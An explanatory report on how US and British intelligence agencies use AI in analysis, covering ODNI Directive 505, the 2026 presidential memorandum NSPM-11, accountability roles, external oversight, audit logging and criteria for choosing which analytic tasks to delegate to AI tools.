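# Human-machine collaboration in intelligence organisations: trust, skills and operating protocols for AI-supported analysis

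## What intelligence analysts do and where AI enters the work

Intelligence analysts study what foreign governments, organisations and individuals are doing or may do next, and write judgements for officials who make decisions. Human-machine collaboration here is the division of that work between analysts and artificial intelligence (AI). Software finds, translates, sorts, summarises or drafts, and an analyst decides what to do with the result. In the United States, 18 organisations collect and analyse intelligence and together form the Intelligence Community (IC). Most agency practice is secret, so there is little public information about their use of AI. Much of what is public comes from officials of two of the organisations, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA).

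### From a question to an answer

Suppose an adviser to the US president asks whether one country is about to attack its neighbour. The analysts who cover the region review the intelligence they already have and soon find gaps. They may know where the army's brigades were last week, for instance, but not whether the government has ordered an attack.

To fill such gaps, analysts tell collectors what is missing. The collectors work in other offices, and often in other agencies. CIA officers, often working under cover, recruit and run foreign agents. The NSA intercepts communications, and other organisations operate satellites or gather public material such as news and social media posts. Most of what they collect needs work before analysts can use it, a step intelligence officers call processing. Linguists transcribe and translate intercepted calls, and imagery specialists find and identify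 the vehicles in photographs.

The analyst then does all-source analysis, which means judging all the reporting together, from intercepts and imagery to human and open sources. In the example, an agent says that the order has gone out, but satellite pictures show no fuel trucks moving. The agent may be wrong or lying, the army may have hidden its fuel, or the attack may still be weeks away. The analyst weighs these explanations, chooses the most likely one and writes a draft.

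Colleagues, editors and managers review the draft, as do analysts at other agencies, who may disagree with it. *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* (Zulauf, 2021), written by a former IC ombudsman for complaints about biased or politicised analysis, describes several layers of editorial review and calls all analysis "a corporate product". The official receives the finished assessment as a paper, an in-person briefing or, if the matter is grave enough, an item in the President's Daily Brief, the IC's daily report to the president. The assessment does not recommend a policy. The official reads it and then asks another question.

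AI can be used at any of these steps, but it does not speed them all up equally. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, points out that an analyst may now get machine-generated correlations in seconds but still wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, someone to validate the sources or a manager to approve the product.

### The rules an assessment has to meet

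Two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the IC, set the rules for finished analysis. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also meet nine standards of "tradecraft", or working methods. These require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, examine other explanations and say whether their view has changed. Words for likelihood have fixed meanings, so "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95. Confidence refers to how well the evidence supports a judgement, and analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, adds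 numbered endnotes. Wherever a judgement depends on a source, a note must let an authorised reader find the original, and the analyst must describe anything that affects the source's credibility.

These rules grew out of two failures. The agencies did not uncover the plot behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they later wrongly told policymakers that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction. The presidential WMD Commission, which investigated the second failure, concluded in 2005 that the IC had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about those weapons. It blamed poor collection, serious analytic errors and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. Congress had already required such standards by law in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007.

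Some in the profession do not fully accept this account. Fingar (2024), who led the reform of analysis after the Act, writes in *From Mandate to Results* that most of the required tradecraft repackaged methods that analysts across the IC already used, and that the law unfairly disparaged all of them for the failings of a few. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, question whether evaluators can apply the standards consistently. The two directives do not mention AI, which has its own directive, but an assessment must still meet them, whoever or whatever wrote the first draft.

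### A flag, a text or a finished piece of work

Analysts have to check very different things depending on which AI tool they use, so it helps to sort the tools by the output the analyst receives.

A classifier outputs a flag or a label. An NSA researcher quoted in GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis* described a very large pile of documents, some important and others completely irrelevant. A person labels part of the pile, the model learns from those labels, and it then sorts the rest. For the question about the attack, a classifier might pick 40 intercepts out of 10,000 because they seem to concern fuel. The analyst still reads the originals. The weakness of this method is that the analyst will probably never see a relevant intercept that the classifier missed.

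Generative AI produces text, images or other content on request. The most familiar examples are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Given the 40 intercepts, such a model produces a one-page summary, which the analyst reads instead of the speakers' own words. A sentence with a dropped "not" or an invented date looks just like a correct one. To catch the error, someone has to check the summary against the intercepts, which uses up some of the time the summary saved.

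An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task of several steps, with little direction between steps. For example, an agent asked whether fuel deliveries to the border have changed since last month could search several databases, choose which records to open, translate them, compare them with counts from satellite images and write a memo with endnotes. An error could occur at any of these steps, and the agent could also miss a search it should have run. The analyst would need a record of the steps to find such errors, because the memo would not show them.

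Systems in use often combine these functions. Ewbank (2024), a former head of digital innovation at the CIA, wrote that the agency used AI for triage (sorting material by urgency and relevance), translation and transcription, and cited its OSIRIS platform as the most vivid example. According to The Cipher Brief, OSIRIS summarises vast amounts of publicly available (open-source) material and lets analysts ask questions about it through a chatbot.

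### What the agencies say they use

On 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave an unusually detailed public account of the agency's use of AI at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He said the CIA would next add AI "coworkers" to the platforms where analysts work. Within a decade, he said, officers would manage teams of AI agents, and the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

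Ellis said the coworkers "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. These claims are hard to reconcile, because key judgements are the main conclusions of an assessment, and whoever drafts a conclusion first has a good deal of influence over the final version. The figure of 300 refers to projects the CIA "tested", including tools for translation and for processing large datasets, according to Politico's article on the speech, reprinted in Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026). The number that analysts now use every day is not public.

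The AI-generated report drew the most attention, but accounts differ on the most important point, how far people took part in it. Politico called it the agency's "first-ever autonomous intelligence report", which was the reporter's phrase and not a quotation. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), published eight days after the speech, first says that the report was written without human involvement and then says only that it may have been. SCSP, which hosted the event, used a much weaker term in its summary of the day, *AI+Intelligence Summit*, calling the same document the CIA's first "AI-assisted" report.

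None of these accounts quotes Ellis on how the CIA made the report. His quoted remarks about people concern the agency's future plans, which Politico reports include ensuring that "human beings are the ones making key decisions". The public record therefore supports the claim that AI generated a report, but doesn't show who chose the subject, checked the text or approved its release. The type of document is also uncertain. One person who attended, writing in Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), credits the report to the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs agents abroad. A single enthusiastic blog post is thin evidence, but if it is right, the document may have passed on collected information without any all-source judgement. It also would not be the first machine-made product in the IC, as The Cipher Brief's article states that some AI-generated products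 based on imagery already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

Ellis told a cybersecurity conference on 8 September that the CIA was already giving officers advanced models, MeriTalk reported. In prepared remarks from June, published by the CIA as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), Director John Ratcliffe promised to take "smart risks" rather than wait for a risk-free approach, but insisted that only people can decide which path to follow.

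The NSA says it has used AI for decades. Its language programme identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, according to The Cipher Brief, so that analysts can concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepted communications. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 8 September that the agency's cybersecurity chief expected AI to do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported six days later that the agency planned to reorganise into five mission centres, one of them for AI, and that the change was expected to begin in October. These are statements of intent, without figures for accuracy or time saved.

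NSA officials also promise that people will stay involved. Deputy director Tim Kosiba said in August that the models' output "will always require that human to double-, triple-check", according to ExecutiveGov. The promise is limited, though, because he said the checking was for compliance with the law, and a lawful summary can still misreport what a foreign general said.

Even less information is available about countries other than the United States. Semafor mentions that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was using AI in 2024, but gives no details. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, is more informative. Dstl staff observed intelligence experts working with old systems and new AI tools, and some analysts told them that working with AI felt like babysitting "a narrow-minded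 genius". Models have improved enormously since 2023, so the remark is weak evidence about today's tools. Dstl's explanation of why analysis is hard to automate and measure is still much more relevant.

### Why this differs from other office work

Intelligence analysts have to consider whether someone planted the information they are reading, which is rarely a concern for someone who asks a chatbot to summarise last quarter's sales. Directive 203 lists "possible denial and deception" among the factors that affect a source's quality, along with the source's motives and biases. In the example of the threatened attack, the general on the intercepted line may know that the NSA is listening and may be speaking to mislead it. Even a perfect AI summary of the call would then repeat the deception.

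Whether an analyst's answer can be checked depends partly on the type of question. Dstl's guide separates puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has a definite answer that new information can supply and someone can check, such as where the tanks are. Mysteries depend on human behaviour, and the guide gives the example of a country's foreign policy in ten years' time. Important questions tend to contain both. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of both the CIA and the NSA, as saying "If it were a fact, it wouldn't be intelligence." The article describes any issue worth an analyst's time as fundamentally uncertain.

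Later events may not show whether an analyst's judgement was right. If the analyst warns of an attack and none comes, the warning may have been mistaken, or it may have prompted the diplomacy that stopped the attack. Many questions therefore have no known correct answer against which to score an AI system. Dstl's researchers ran controlled experiments on AI support for analysts and found them less helpful than they had hoped, partly because there may be too few people and too little data for a statistically significant result. The difficulty is smaller for puzzles, which helps explain why AI has advanced furthest in imagery, intercepts and open sources, where, as The Cipher Brief's article notes, data are plentiful and results measurable.

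Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to study how intelligence agencies use AI. When the American Civil Liberties Union requested NSA records in March 2024, it complained that the public knew little about how the agency's AI affected Americans, despite intelligence agencies' commitments to transparency (ACLU, 2024). Independent researchers also cannot run an agency's system on its classified data, so they use public documents and often test people who are not analysts.

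With so few outside checks, much depends on what each analyst does with an output. Trust is the user's self-reported attitude to a system, while reliance is whether the user accepts, checks or rejects its output. An analyst may report low trust in a summarising tool in a survey but still rely on it heavily, pasting its text into a draft when a briefing is due in an hour.

Human control is the practical ability of responsible staff to understand, reject, correct and stop what a system does. It depends on the organisation as much as on the analyst. Authority alone does not give staff this ability. A manager who approves forty machine-drafted reports in an hour has the authority to reject any of them, but not the time to find out which ones to reject.

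## Who answers for AI: officers, expert groups and outside overseers

When an AI system contributes to a wrong assessment, the analyst is rarely the only person responsible. Suppose the classifier that sorts calls about the threatened attack misses a quartermaster's order for fuel because he uses a slang word that wasn't in its training data. The analyst reports no sign of fuel moving, and the army attacks a week later. The analyst answers for that statement, but other people chose the classifier, approved it for that language and decided how often to test it. Unless the agency named these people beforehand, each can blame another.

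In the United States, the main rule on who answers for AI in intelligence agencies is Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended. A later technical amendment brought it into line with President Trump's orders on diversity and gender.

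### What Directive 505 requires

The directive creates chief AI officers at two levels. The head of each agency designates one, who should be a senior official with the authority to speak for the agency on AI, enough expertise for the job and a clear understanding of what AI the agency builds, buys and uses. The director designates another for the whole IC, who is accountable for carrying out the directive, issues common guidance and chairs a council of the agencies' officers.

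In 2024, Federal News Network's *S&T official picked to lead intelligence community's AI work* reported that John Beieler, Haines's science and technology adviser, had become chief AI officer. It also reported that a council of officers from all 18 organisations had been meeting every two weeks and was writing what became Directive 505. Congress had already told the director of national intelligence to set policies for acquiring and using AI, including minimum performance guidelines for models.

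Nine senior officials advise the council. They cover data, information technology, information security, finance, purchasing, personnel, counterintelligence, privacy and "mission integration", the part of ODNI that coordinates collection and analysis. The list includes no general counsel, no inspector general, nobody whose main job is testing and no analyst who uses the tools every day.

The council sets direction, but each agency approves its own systems. If an agency wants to use a language model to summarise intercepted calls between soldiers, it must evaluate the proposal and make sure the model suits that use. An earlier approval to summarise newspaper articles would not be enough, because a model that handles edited prose well may fail when people talk over each other on a bad line.

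The agency must also write an impact assessment, which examines the harm a system could do and to whom. For the intercept summariser, the assessment might cover what happens when an American's name turns up in a foreign call. The agency then enters the model in a registry, a central inventory that the IC's chief AI officer designates and other agencies can search. Sensitive entries may go into separate registries. If staff discover that a model invents dates, they could use the registry to find out who else uses it, provided the entries record that information. The directive leaves the IC's chief AI officer to decide what the entries contain.

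Once the system is in use, the agency keeps testing it and audits it periodically. If an expected change to the system could seriously disrupt another agency's work, the agency must tell the IC's chief AI officer at least 30 days in advance. Agencies need procedures for reporting misuse, anonymously where appropriate, to their own chief AI officer and to oversight offices, and they must tell users how to raise a concern. They also need a process for deciding who is accountable when an output is inaccurate or biased. Under the directive, IC staff are still "responsible and accountable" for analysis and decisions that draw on AI. The directive also covers training, the labelling of AI-made data and the right to reject a model's findings.

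Each agency's chief AI officer must also determine whether a model could reveal classified data it has been exposed to. If it could, its outputs normally take the highest classification of that data. For example, if a model could reveal top secret intercepts it was trained on, even its summary of a newspaper article would be top secret, unless existing classification guidance let staff mark it lower. An agency's choice of training data can therefore affect whether its analysts can share such summaries with allies.

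The head of an agency may also waive a minimum risk practice, one of the precautions that agencies must normally take. The agency must report each waiver or renewal to the IC's chief AI officer within three days of granting it, and that officer makes the report available to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. The directive does not give either official the power to overturn a waiver.

Audits have a similar weakness because each agency audits its own AI, and the directive requires only that the agency's own staff can review and verify the results. The ODNI privacy officer must report to the director on AI oversight at least once a year, but the directive does not require anyone to publish the report.

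### The specialists behind the chief AI officer

A chief AI officer cannot judge army slang, privacy law and the security of a data centre alone, so the agency needs specialists who can. Data officers know what data a model was trained on and which databases it can access. Directive 505 requires the IC's chief data officer to set minimum standards for documenting training data. For the fuel classifier, such documentation could have shown which languages and dialects the training calls contained, and perhaps that none of the calls came from supply units.

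Testers try the system on the kind of material the agency handles. They should not work for the office that built or bought it, since that office wants a good score. Privacy and legal staff decide whether the agency may use the data. Under Directive 505, agencies must consult their senior privacy official about safeguards. The Attorney General's guidelines for intelligence agencies prevail if the directive's guidance on Americans' information appears to conflict with them.

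Someone also has to check whether the material going into the model is genuine. Directive 505 requires agencies to track the origin of each model and, as far as practicable, to trace data from input to output. But it does not assign anyone to check whether a recording is fake before a model summarises it. A small data-authentication cell could do this, with specialists in image and audio forensics working with counterintelligence officers who know how the agency obtained the item.

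The analysts who will use the system are the easiest group to forget, but they know which errors matter. A tester may count a clumsy phrase and a wrong date as one error each, but a wrong date on a fuel order could make a routine delivery look like preparation for war. Analysts who represent their colleagues need time set aside for the job, or they will attend one meeting and then stop coming because of their deadlines.

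Some of the 18 organisations may be too small to staff all these groups. They could use a larger agency's test results, but they would still have to test the system on a sample of their own material, because the directive requires each agency to judge whether a system suits its own use.

Specialists can advise, but someone has to decide. Directive 505 requires agency heads to set up an approval process and the chief AI officer to oversee a system until it is removed. It does not specify who signs an approval or who may switch a system off. The last column of the table below contains a proposal for one workable arrangement that fits the directive, though agencies may well choose another.

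| Decision | What Directive 505 settles | A workable assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a new use | The agency must have a process for evaluating and approving it | The chief AI officer signs after written findings from testers, privacy staff and lawyers; the head of the analytic unit accepts the remaining risk |
| Extend a system to another task | The agency must make sure the AI suits the given use | The same people decide again, with tests on the new task |
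| Waive a minimum risk practice | The agency head issues the waiver; the agency reports it within three days | The agency head signs, with written reasons and an end date |
| Suspend a system | No named official | The chief AI officer, the head of testing or the manager of the analytic unit can each stop it at once; only the chief AI officer can restart it |
| Retire a system | The chief AI officer oversees removal from use | The chief AI officer decides, after data officers have saved the records and users have a replacement |

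This arrangement makes a system easier to stop than to start. If the head of testing suspends a good summariser by mistake, analysts read the intercepts themselves for an afternoon, which does less harm than letting a bad summariser's errors into finished assessments because nobody dared to suspend it. A mistaken suspension does more harm in a crisis, when 10,000 intercepts may arrive overnight and no one has time to read them. The agency therefore needs a fallback, such as an older classifier or a list of linguists on call, before it gives anyone the power to suspend a system.

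Testers need their own power because chief AI officers have two jobs that can conflict. Directive 505 requires the IC's officer to speed up AI adoption and manage its risks. Some agencies have combined similar roles. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer as well as its chief data scientist for operations, and led AI adoption across agencies, according to the biography in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Someone who holds both roles will understand the systems very well but will find it awkward to stop a project they have promoted.

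Agencies must then decide where to place the specialists. A central group can hold every system to the same standard and notice patterns. If two teams complain that a model drops the word "not", the group can recognise a single fault that each team had put down to bad luck. However, a central tester who doesn't know the region might score the translation of the quartermaster's call as fluent and never learn that he was talking about fuel. A specialist who sat with the analysts would probably hear about it the same morning, but would also share the team's deadlines and may have recommended the tool, which could make it harder to assess the tool impartially.

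There is little public evidence on which arrangement works better in an intelligence agency. Congress has pushed for more sharing of AI systems. Section 6602 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the IC's chief information officer to identify common AI systems that agencies could reuse without much modification, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*. Reuse saves money but spreads any fault in the shared model, which is a good reason to have one group that can warn every user. It is probably most sensible to keep approval and testing in a central group and place some of its specialists in the analytic teams. These specialists would report faults directly to the central group, so that a team manager in a hurry could not hold the reports back.

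### What Memorandum 11 changed

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, directs the military, the IC and other national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It groups its aims under four headings. "Adoption" means getting the most advanced models to staff without delay, and "adaptation" means fitting commercial or open-source products to the agencies' work. "Assurance" requires systems to be reliable and controllable, and agencies to test them. "Accountability" leaves agency heads and military commanders responsible for lawful use.

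The memorandum also rescinds President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, and its "associated guidance". The most important guidance was a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. It prohibited certain uses of AI, identified "high-impact" uses that needed more scrutiny and set minimum precautions for agencies, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group.

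#### The replacements that fell due in September and October

Memorandum 11 set deadlines for new rules, with four items due by 3 September, 90 days after it was signed. The most important for analysts is a policy on governing AI in national security systems, which the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office were to write together. The policy should match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate, so it could restore some written safeguards. No published version had appeared by early December.

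The policy may exist but not be public, or it may be late. The committee that has to write it was being re-established in June under a policy Trump signed that month, according to *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026).

The Pentagon was due to update its directive on autonomous weapons on the same day, but it had not published a new version by early December either. The existing directive dates from January 2023, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The other two September items were a plan for access to computing power and a classified annex, which outsiders would not expect to see.

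Seven more tasks were due by 3 October:

- a review of purchasing rules, to bring in new models faster
- partnerships with companies to protect advanced AI
- shared exchanges for data and models
- a reserve of outside AI experts
- a training curriculum
- a joint strategy for AI risk and security
- standard methods for testing AI

It is uncertain how many of these the agencies finished on time. Several do not require a public document. White House officials review the risk strategy and the testing methods before any publication, so an agency could meet its deadline without the public knowing.

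#### Does Directive 505 still stand?

Directive 505 probably remains in force, though with a gap. ODNI's *IC Policies & Directives* describes its list as one of "active, unclassified policies". A copy of that list from 15 July 2026, nearly six weeks after Memorandum 11, included the directive. A week later, a separate list kept by the Federation of American Scientists, which marks other items as rescinded, did not mark Directive 505 that way. The director could have withdrawn it since, but there is no public sign of that.

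The legal argument also favours the survival of Directive 505. The directive rests on the National Security Act of 1947, a 2023 intelligence law and Executive Order 12333, the basic order on intelligence activities, and Memorandum 11 did not repeal any of them. The memorandum directs agencies to update their policies after the new guidance comes out, which implies that the old policies continue until then. The counterargument is that Directive 505 was written to advance the goals of the 2024 memorandum, so it could count as "associated guidance", a phrase Memorandum 11 does not define.

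The president's rescission of the 2024 memorandum's list of minimum practices leaves a gap in the directive's rules on risk. Agencies must conduct impact assessments "consistent with" the memorandum and its Framework. The IC's own risk framework must include the restrictions and minimum practices from those documents, and the waiver rule applies to those practices. If the IC's chief AI officer has already copied the practices into a separate IC document, agencies may still be following that document. Otherwise, they must report waivers from a rescinded list. The chief AI officers, the council, the registry, approval for each use, misuse reports and audits do not depend on the 2024 documents.

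Directive 505 exempts free public chatbots, and other tools that staff use without charge on the same terms as everyone else, from everything except its section on the risk framework. Memorandum 11 has undermined that section more than any other part of the directive, because the section takes its minimum content from the 2024 rules.

The IC's page on AI ethics, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, still listed the 2024 Framework on 7 July, a month after its rescission, most likely because nobody had updated the page. In March 2026, before the memorandum, ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* had already announced work on a policy framework, governance and standards to speed up the adoption of AI. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption*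 added few details about what the framework would require.

Congress has been giving chief AI officers a firmer legal basis, even as the rules they enforce have become less certain. Section 6602, enacted in December 2025, designates these officers and requires agencies to track the performance of AI systems, according to the summary in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) from AGORA, a database of AI laws. A House bill from July 2026 would establish in law a chief AI officer for the whole IC, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Executive Gov described the officer's role as coordinating AI strategy.

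#### Continuity or the removal of safeguards

Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon under Biden, thinks the new memorandum contains "more continuity than change". In his half of an article with Nguyen for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, he points to its emphasis on human responsibility, which is consistent with the Biden memorandum and which experts from both parties have supported for years. But he doubts that anyone will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI, and he wants Congress to watch closely.

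Nguyen argues instead that Trump's approach, like Biden's, treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. He accepts that the method has changed. Biden's approach sent advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, whereas Trump's brings testing into the national security agencies and writes it into contracts. Nguyen calls the new approach "assured intelligence", meaning that the government uses technology it cannot build itself but develops its own means of checking it. He thinks the approach is unfinished, because the memorandum forbids unlawful domestic surveillance without settling who decides what is lawful. He wants Congress to put the main safeguards into law.

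Others see a sharper break. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from "cautious governance first" to adoption first. EPIC goes further and accuses the administration of giving "lip service" to rights while telling agencies little about how to protect them. It says the old Framework set out prohibited uses and concrete steps, while the memorandum has no equivalent. It also objects to the memorandum's reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also extend to non-citizens in the United States.

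The objection about citizens is legally the weaker one. A presidential memorandum cannot narrow the Constitution, this one requires agencies to follow applicable law, and Directive 505 still refers to "U.S. persons", a wider term than citizens. On the missing Framework, EPIC has the stronger argument for now. Horowitz is right that the principle of human responsibility has survived, but a privacy officer cannot work out from that principle which uses are forbidden or need further review. Suppose an analyst asks to run a tool that rates the loyalty of foreign officials from their messages, including some to relatives in Ohio. Under the 2024 rules, the privacy officer could check whether a list covered that use. Until the new policy appears, the officer has only the general law, any rules the agency has kept, and the principle that the agency's head is accountable.

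The administration responds to such criticism that accountability already exists. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to ensure responsible use while giving intelligence professionals the most advanced systems. The memorandum attributes slow adoption to "undue bureaucracy" under earlier governments, and makes agency heads and commanders answer for privacy and civil liberties at every level. This identifies who is to blame after a failure but is less useful for preventing one, because the head of a large agency will not know about one badly chosen classifier unless someone lower down has the duty to test it and report.

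### Checks from outside the agencies

Nearly all the officials described so far work for an agency or for ODNI. In the United States the main outside check is Congress, whose intelligence committees can demand secret documents. The House bill of July 2026 would also give the IC's inspector general new powers, according to Federal News Network. An inspector general is part of the executive branch but investigates independently of the managers who run a system.

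In Britain, much of the recent criticism comes from campaigners. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published on 3 November 2026, covers how British intelligence agencies use AI and how the law regulates it. It concludes that the agencies are "likely" using AI to summarise, translate, find important items in large collections, judge the sentiment of texts and profile people. Because there is little public information, Privacy International relied partly on what other countries do and what the tools can do.

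The evidence is stronger for some of these uses than for others. In a companion essay with the same title, Privacy International quotes a 2024 joint statement by the heads of the CIA and MI6, who said they were using AI to summarise and to find key information. That is good evidence for those two uses. The essay also cites government spending, including an extra £330 million over four years for a fund that invests in security technology, and a contract with Amazon to host intelligence data. Such spending shows that the agencies can obtain the technology, but not that anyone is using it to profile people.

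The findings about law are firmer, because anyone can check them against the statutes. The report finds that British agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. The main law written for them, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, governs powers such as interception and the use of bulk datasets. Privacy International argues that the Act leaves serious gaps now that agencies have AI, and wants stronger safeguards and bans on some uses, especially automated decisions. The group goes too far when its essay suggests a suspicion that most of the world's agencies use AI with "few guardrails or consequences", because it studied the law of only one country. An exemption from general law also does not remove the special rules that apply to intelligence.

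One difficulty with those rules is that an agency may intrude on privacy after it has lawfully obtained the data. Software can compare millions of messages and infer who is ill or in debt, though no person reads most of them. An overseer who examines only the warrant for collecting the messages would miss what the software did with them. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) studied this problem for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, focusing on agencies with legal powers to intrude on private life.

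British officials can reply that they have sought outside review. GCHQ, which intercepts communications, commissioned *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, an independent study for which RUSI, a defence think tank, consulted companies, academics and civil society as well as officials. The government also asked David Anderson, a senior lawyer, to review proposed changes to the Investigatory Powers Act. In *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, Anderson (2023) backed lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, subject to conditions on how datasets enter that category. Both reviews put informed criticism on the public record, but they dealt with policy and law, and neither was an audit of a working AI system.

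New Zealand's intelligence watchdog, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS), proposed something closer to an audit, a review of how the country's intelligence and security agencies use AI or plan to. IGIS began with a research paper on AI rules at home and abroad and on what was publicly known about the agencies' use of AI, and left their actual practice to a later report. That order makes sense because, where the law has few rules on AI, an auditor has to decide what counts as good practice before judging whether an agency has followed it.

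#### What an auditor would need to see

To find out why the classifier missed the quartermaster's call, an auditor would start with the approval record, checking who signed it, for what task and languages, and based on which tests. The impact assessment and any waivers would show which risks the agency knew about and accepted. The auditor would then need to know which version of the model was running that day and what had changed since the tests. Directive 505's rules on approval, registration and documentation already require many of these records in some form.

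The auditor next needs records of the system at work. A log should show that the call reached the classifier, what score it received and where the agency had set the cut-off. If the classifier discarded the call and the agency then deleted it, nobody could discover the mistake, so the agency has to keep at least a random sample of rejected material. For a summariser, the auditor needs the original, the instructions given to the model and the exact text it produced. Running the model again may not help, because it may produce different words or the supplier may have withdrawn that version. Records of what the analyst opened, accepted or changed would show whether anyone had a real chance to catch the error. The auditor should also see complaints from users, who may have noticed the problem with slang months earlier.

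Keeping these logs is risky because they would hold secret intercepts and private messages, including those of innocent people, and would be a target for foreign spies. Privacy staff may want the agency to delete them quickly, while auditors want them kept. One compromise is to keep full records for a short, fixed period and a smaller sample for longer, with access only for cleared auditors who don't work for the unit under review. The agency has to settle this before the system goes live, because it can't later recreate logs it didn't keep.

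## Choosing which tasks to give the machine

Directive 505 requires each agency to ensure that an AI system suits its use, so someone has to decide what counts as one use. "Analysis" is too broad to count as one. In the example of the threatened attack, the team might reasonably let a model translate a newspaper article about fuel prices, but it would be reckless to let the same model write the sentence in which the team tells the president's adviser whether the army will cross the border. A team can divide the work more safely if it lists the tasks in an analyst's week and judges each by the same criteria before anyone looks at a product.

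### Listing the tasks

John Mohr, a Defense Department analyst, briefly described his working day in the December 2025 issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, something analysts rarely do in public. He sorts email, skims the overnight intelligence, reviews his team's drafts and attends meetings. As a senior analyst, he probably reviews more and writes less than his junior colleagues.

*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), which the Special Competitive Studies Project wrote with an Australian think tank after workshops in Washington and Canberra, gives a fuller list of analysts' tasks. Analysts triage new information, do research and organise data, plan a product, draft it, check its tradecraft and deal with the officials who read it.

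An entry like "research" is too broad for a task list, because it could mean translating a call or searching ten years of records for a name. A useful entry states what goes in, what comes out and who will read it. Summarising 40 intercepts for an analyst who will read them anyway is a different task from summarising them for an official who won't. The model does the same thing in both cases, but only the analyst will find anything the summary leaves out.

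### Five criteria

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists eleven characteristics of a task that matter when someone delegates it. The three that matter most for analysis are how easily someone can check the result, how much harm an error does, and whether anyone can undo it. Intelligence work needs two more: whether opponents could have planted false information in the material, and how much analysts learn about their subject by doing the task themselves, even when it is dull.

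**Ease of checking.** Delegating a task saves time only if checking and correcting the output takes less time than doing the task. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to read 40 intercepts, and a model summarises them in 20 sentences. If comparing each sentence with the original takes three minutes, checking takes an hour and the analyst saves an hour. However, this check finds only errors in what the summary contains. To find omissions, the analyst has to read all 40 intercepts, which eliminates the time saving.

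Before giving the machine a task, the team should ask what would happen if it made a mistake and nobody noticed. Errors early in the work tend to do more harm than they seem to, because later work builds on them. A wrong date in a translation can pass into the summary, the draft and the briefing.

The choice of tasks should depend partly on whether the machine's actions can be undone. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending one. Most analytic work is reversible until it leaves the team, but there are exceptions. The Special Competitive Studies Project imagined an AI agent that would find gaps in the reporting on a foreign military site, send requests to the units that manage satellites, and draft cables to guide human collectors. A badly worded request to a human source could expose that person, and a later correction would not undo the exposure.

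The team should judge how exposed a task is to deception by asking who produced the input and whether they would gain by misleading the reader. A railway timetable is fairly safe, although a government could falsify it, and a general's telephone call is much less safe. An opponent who works out which words a classifier flags can also stop using them.

Intelligence practitioners at the workshops in Washington and Canberra said that analysts build expertise while doing triage. Loosely relevant material helped them understand their subject and notice connections they had undervalued, so they warned against a filter that was too precise. An analyst who sees only the 40 intercepts about fuel may never learn how supply officers normally talk, and so may not notice when one of them sounds frightened.

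It would be a mistake to turn these criteria into scores and add them up, because four good scores could then hide one disastrous one. A better method is to let each bad answer trigger its own precaution:

- If an error would be serious and irreversible, a person does the task or checks every output before it leaves the team.
- If the output is hard to check, analysts treat it as a suggestion and do not use it as evidence.
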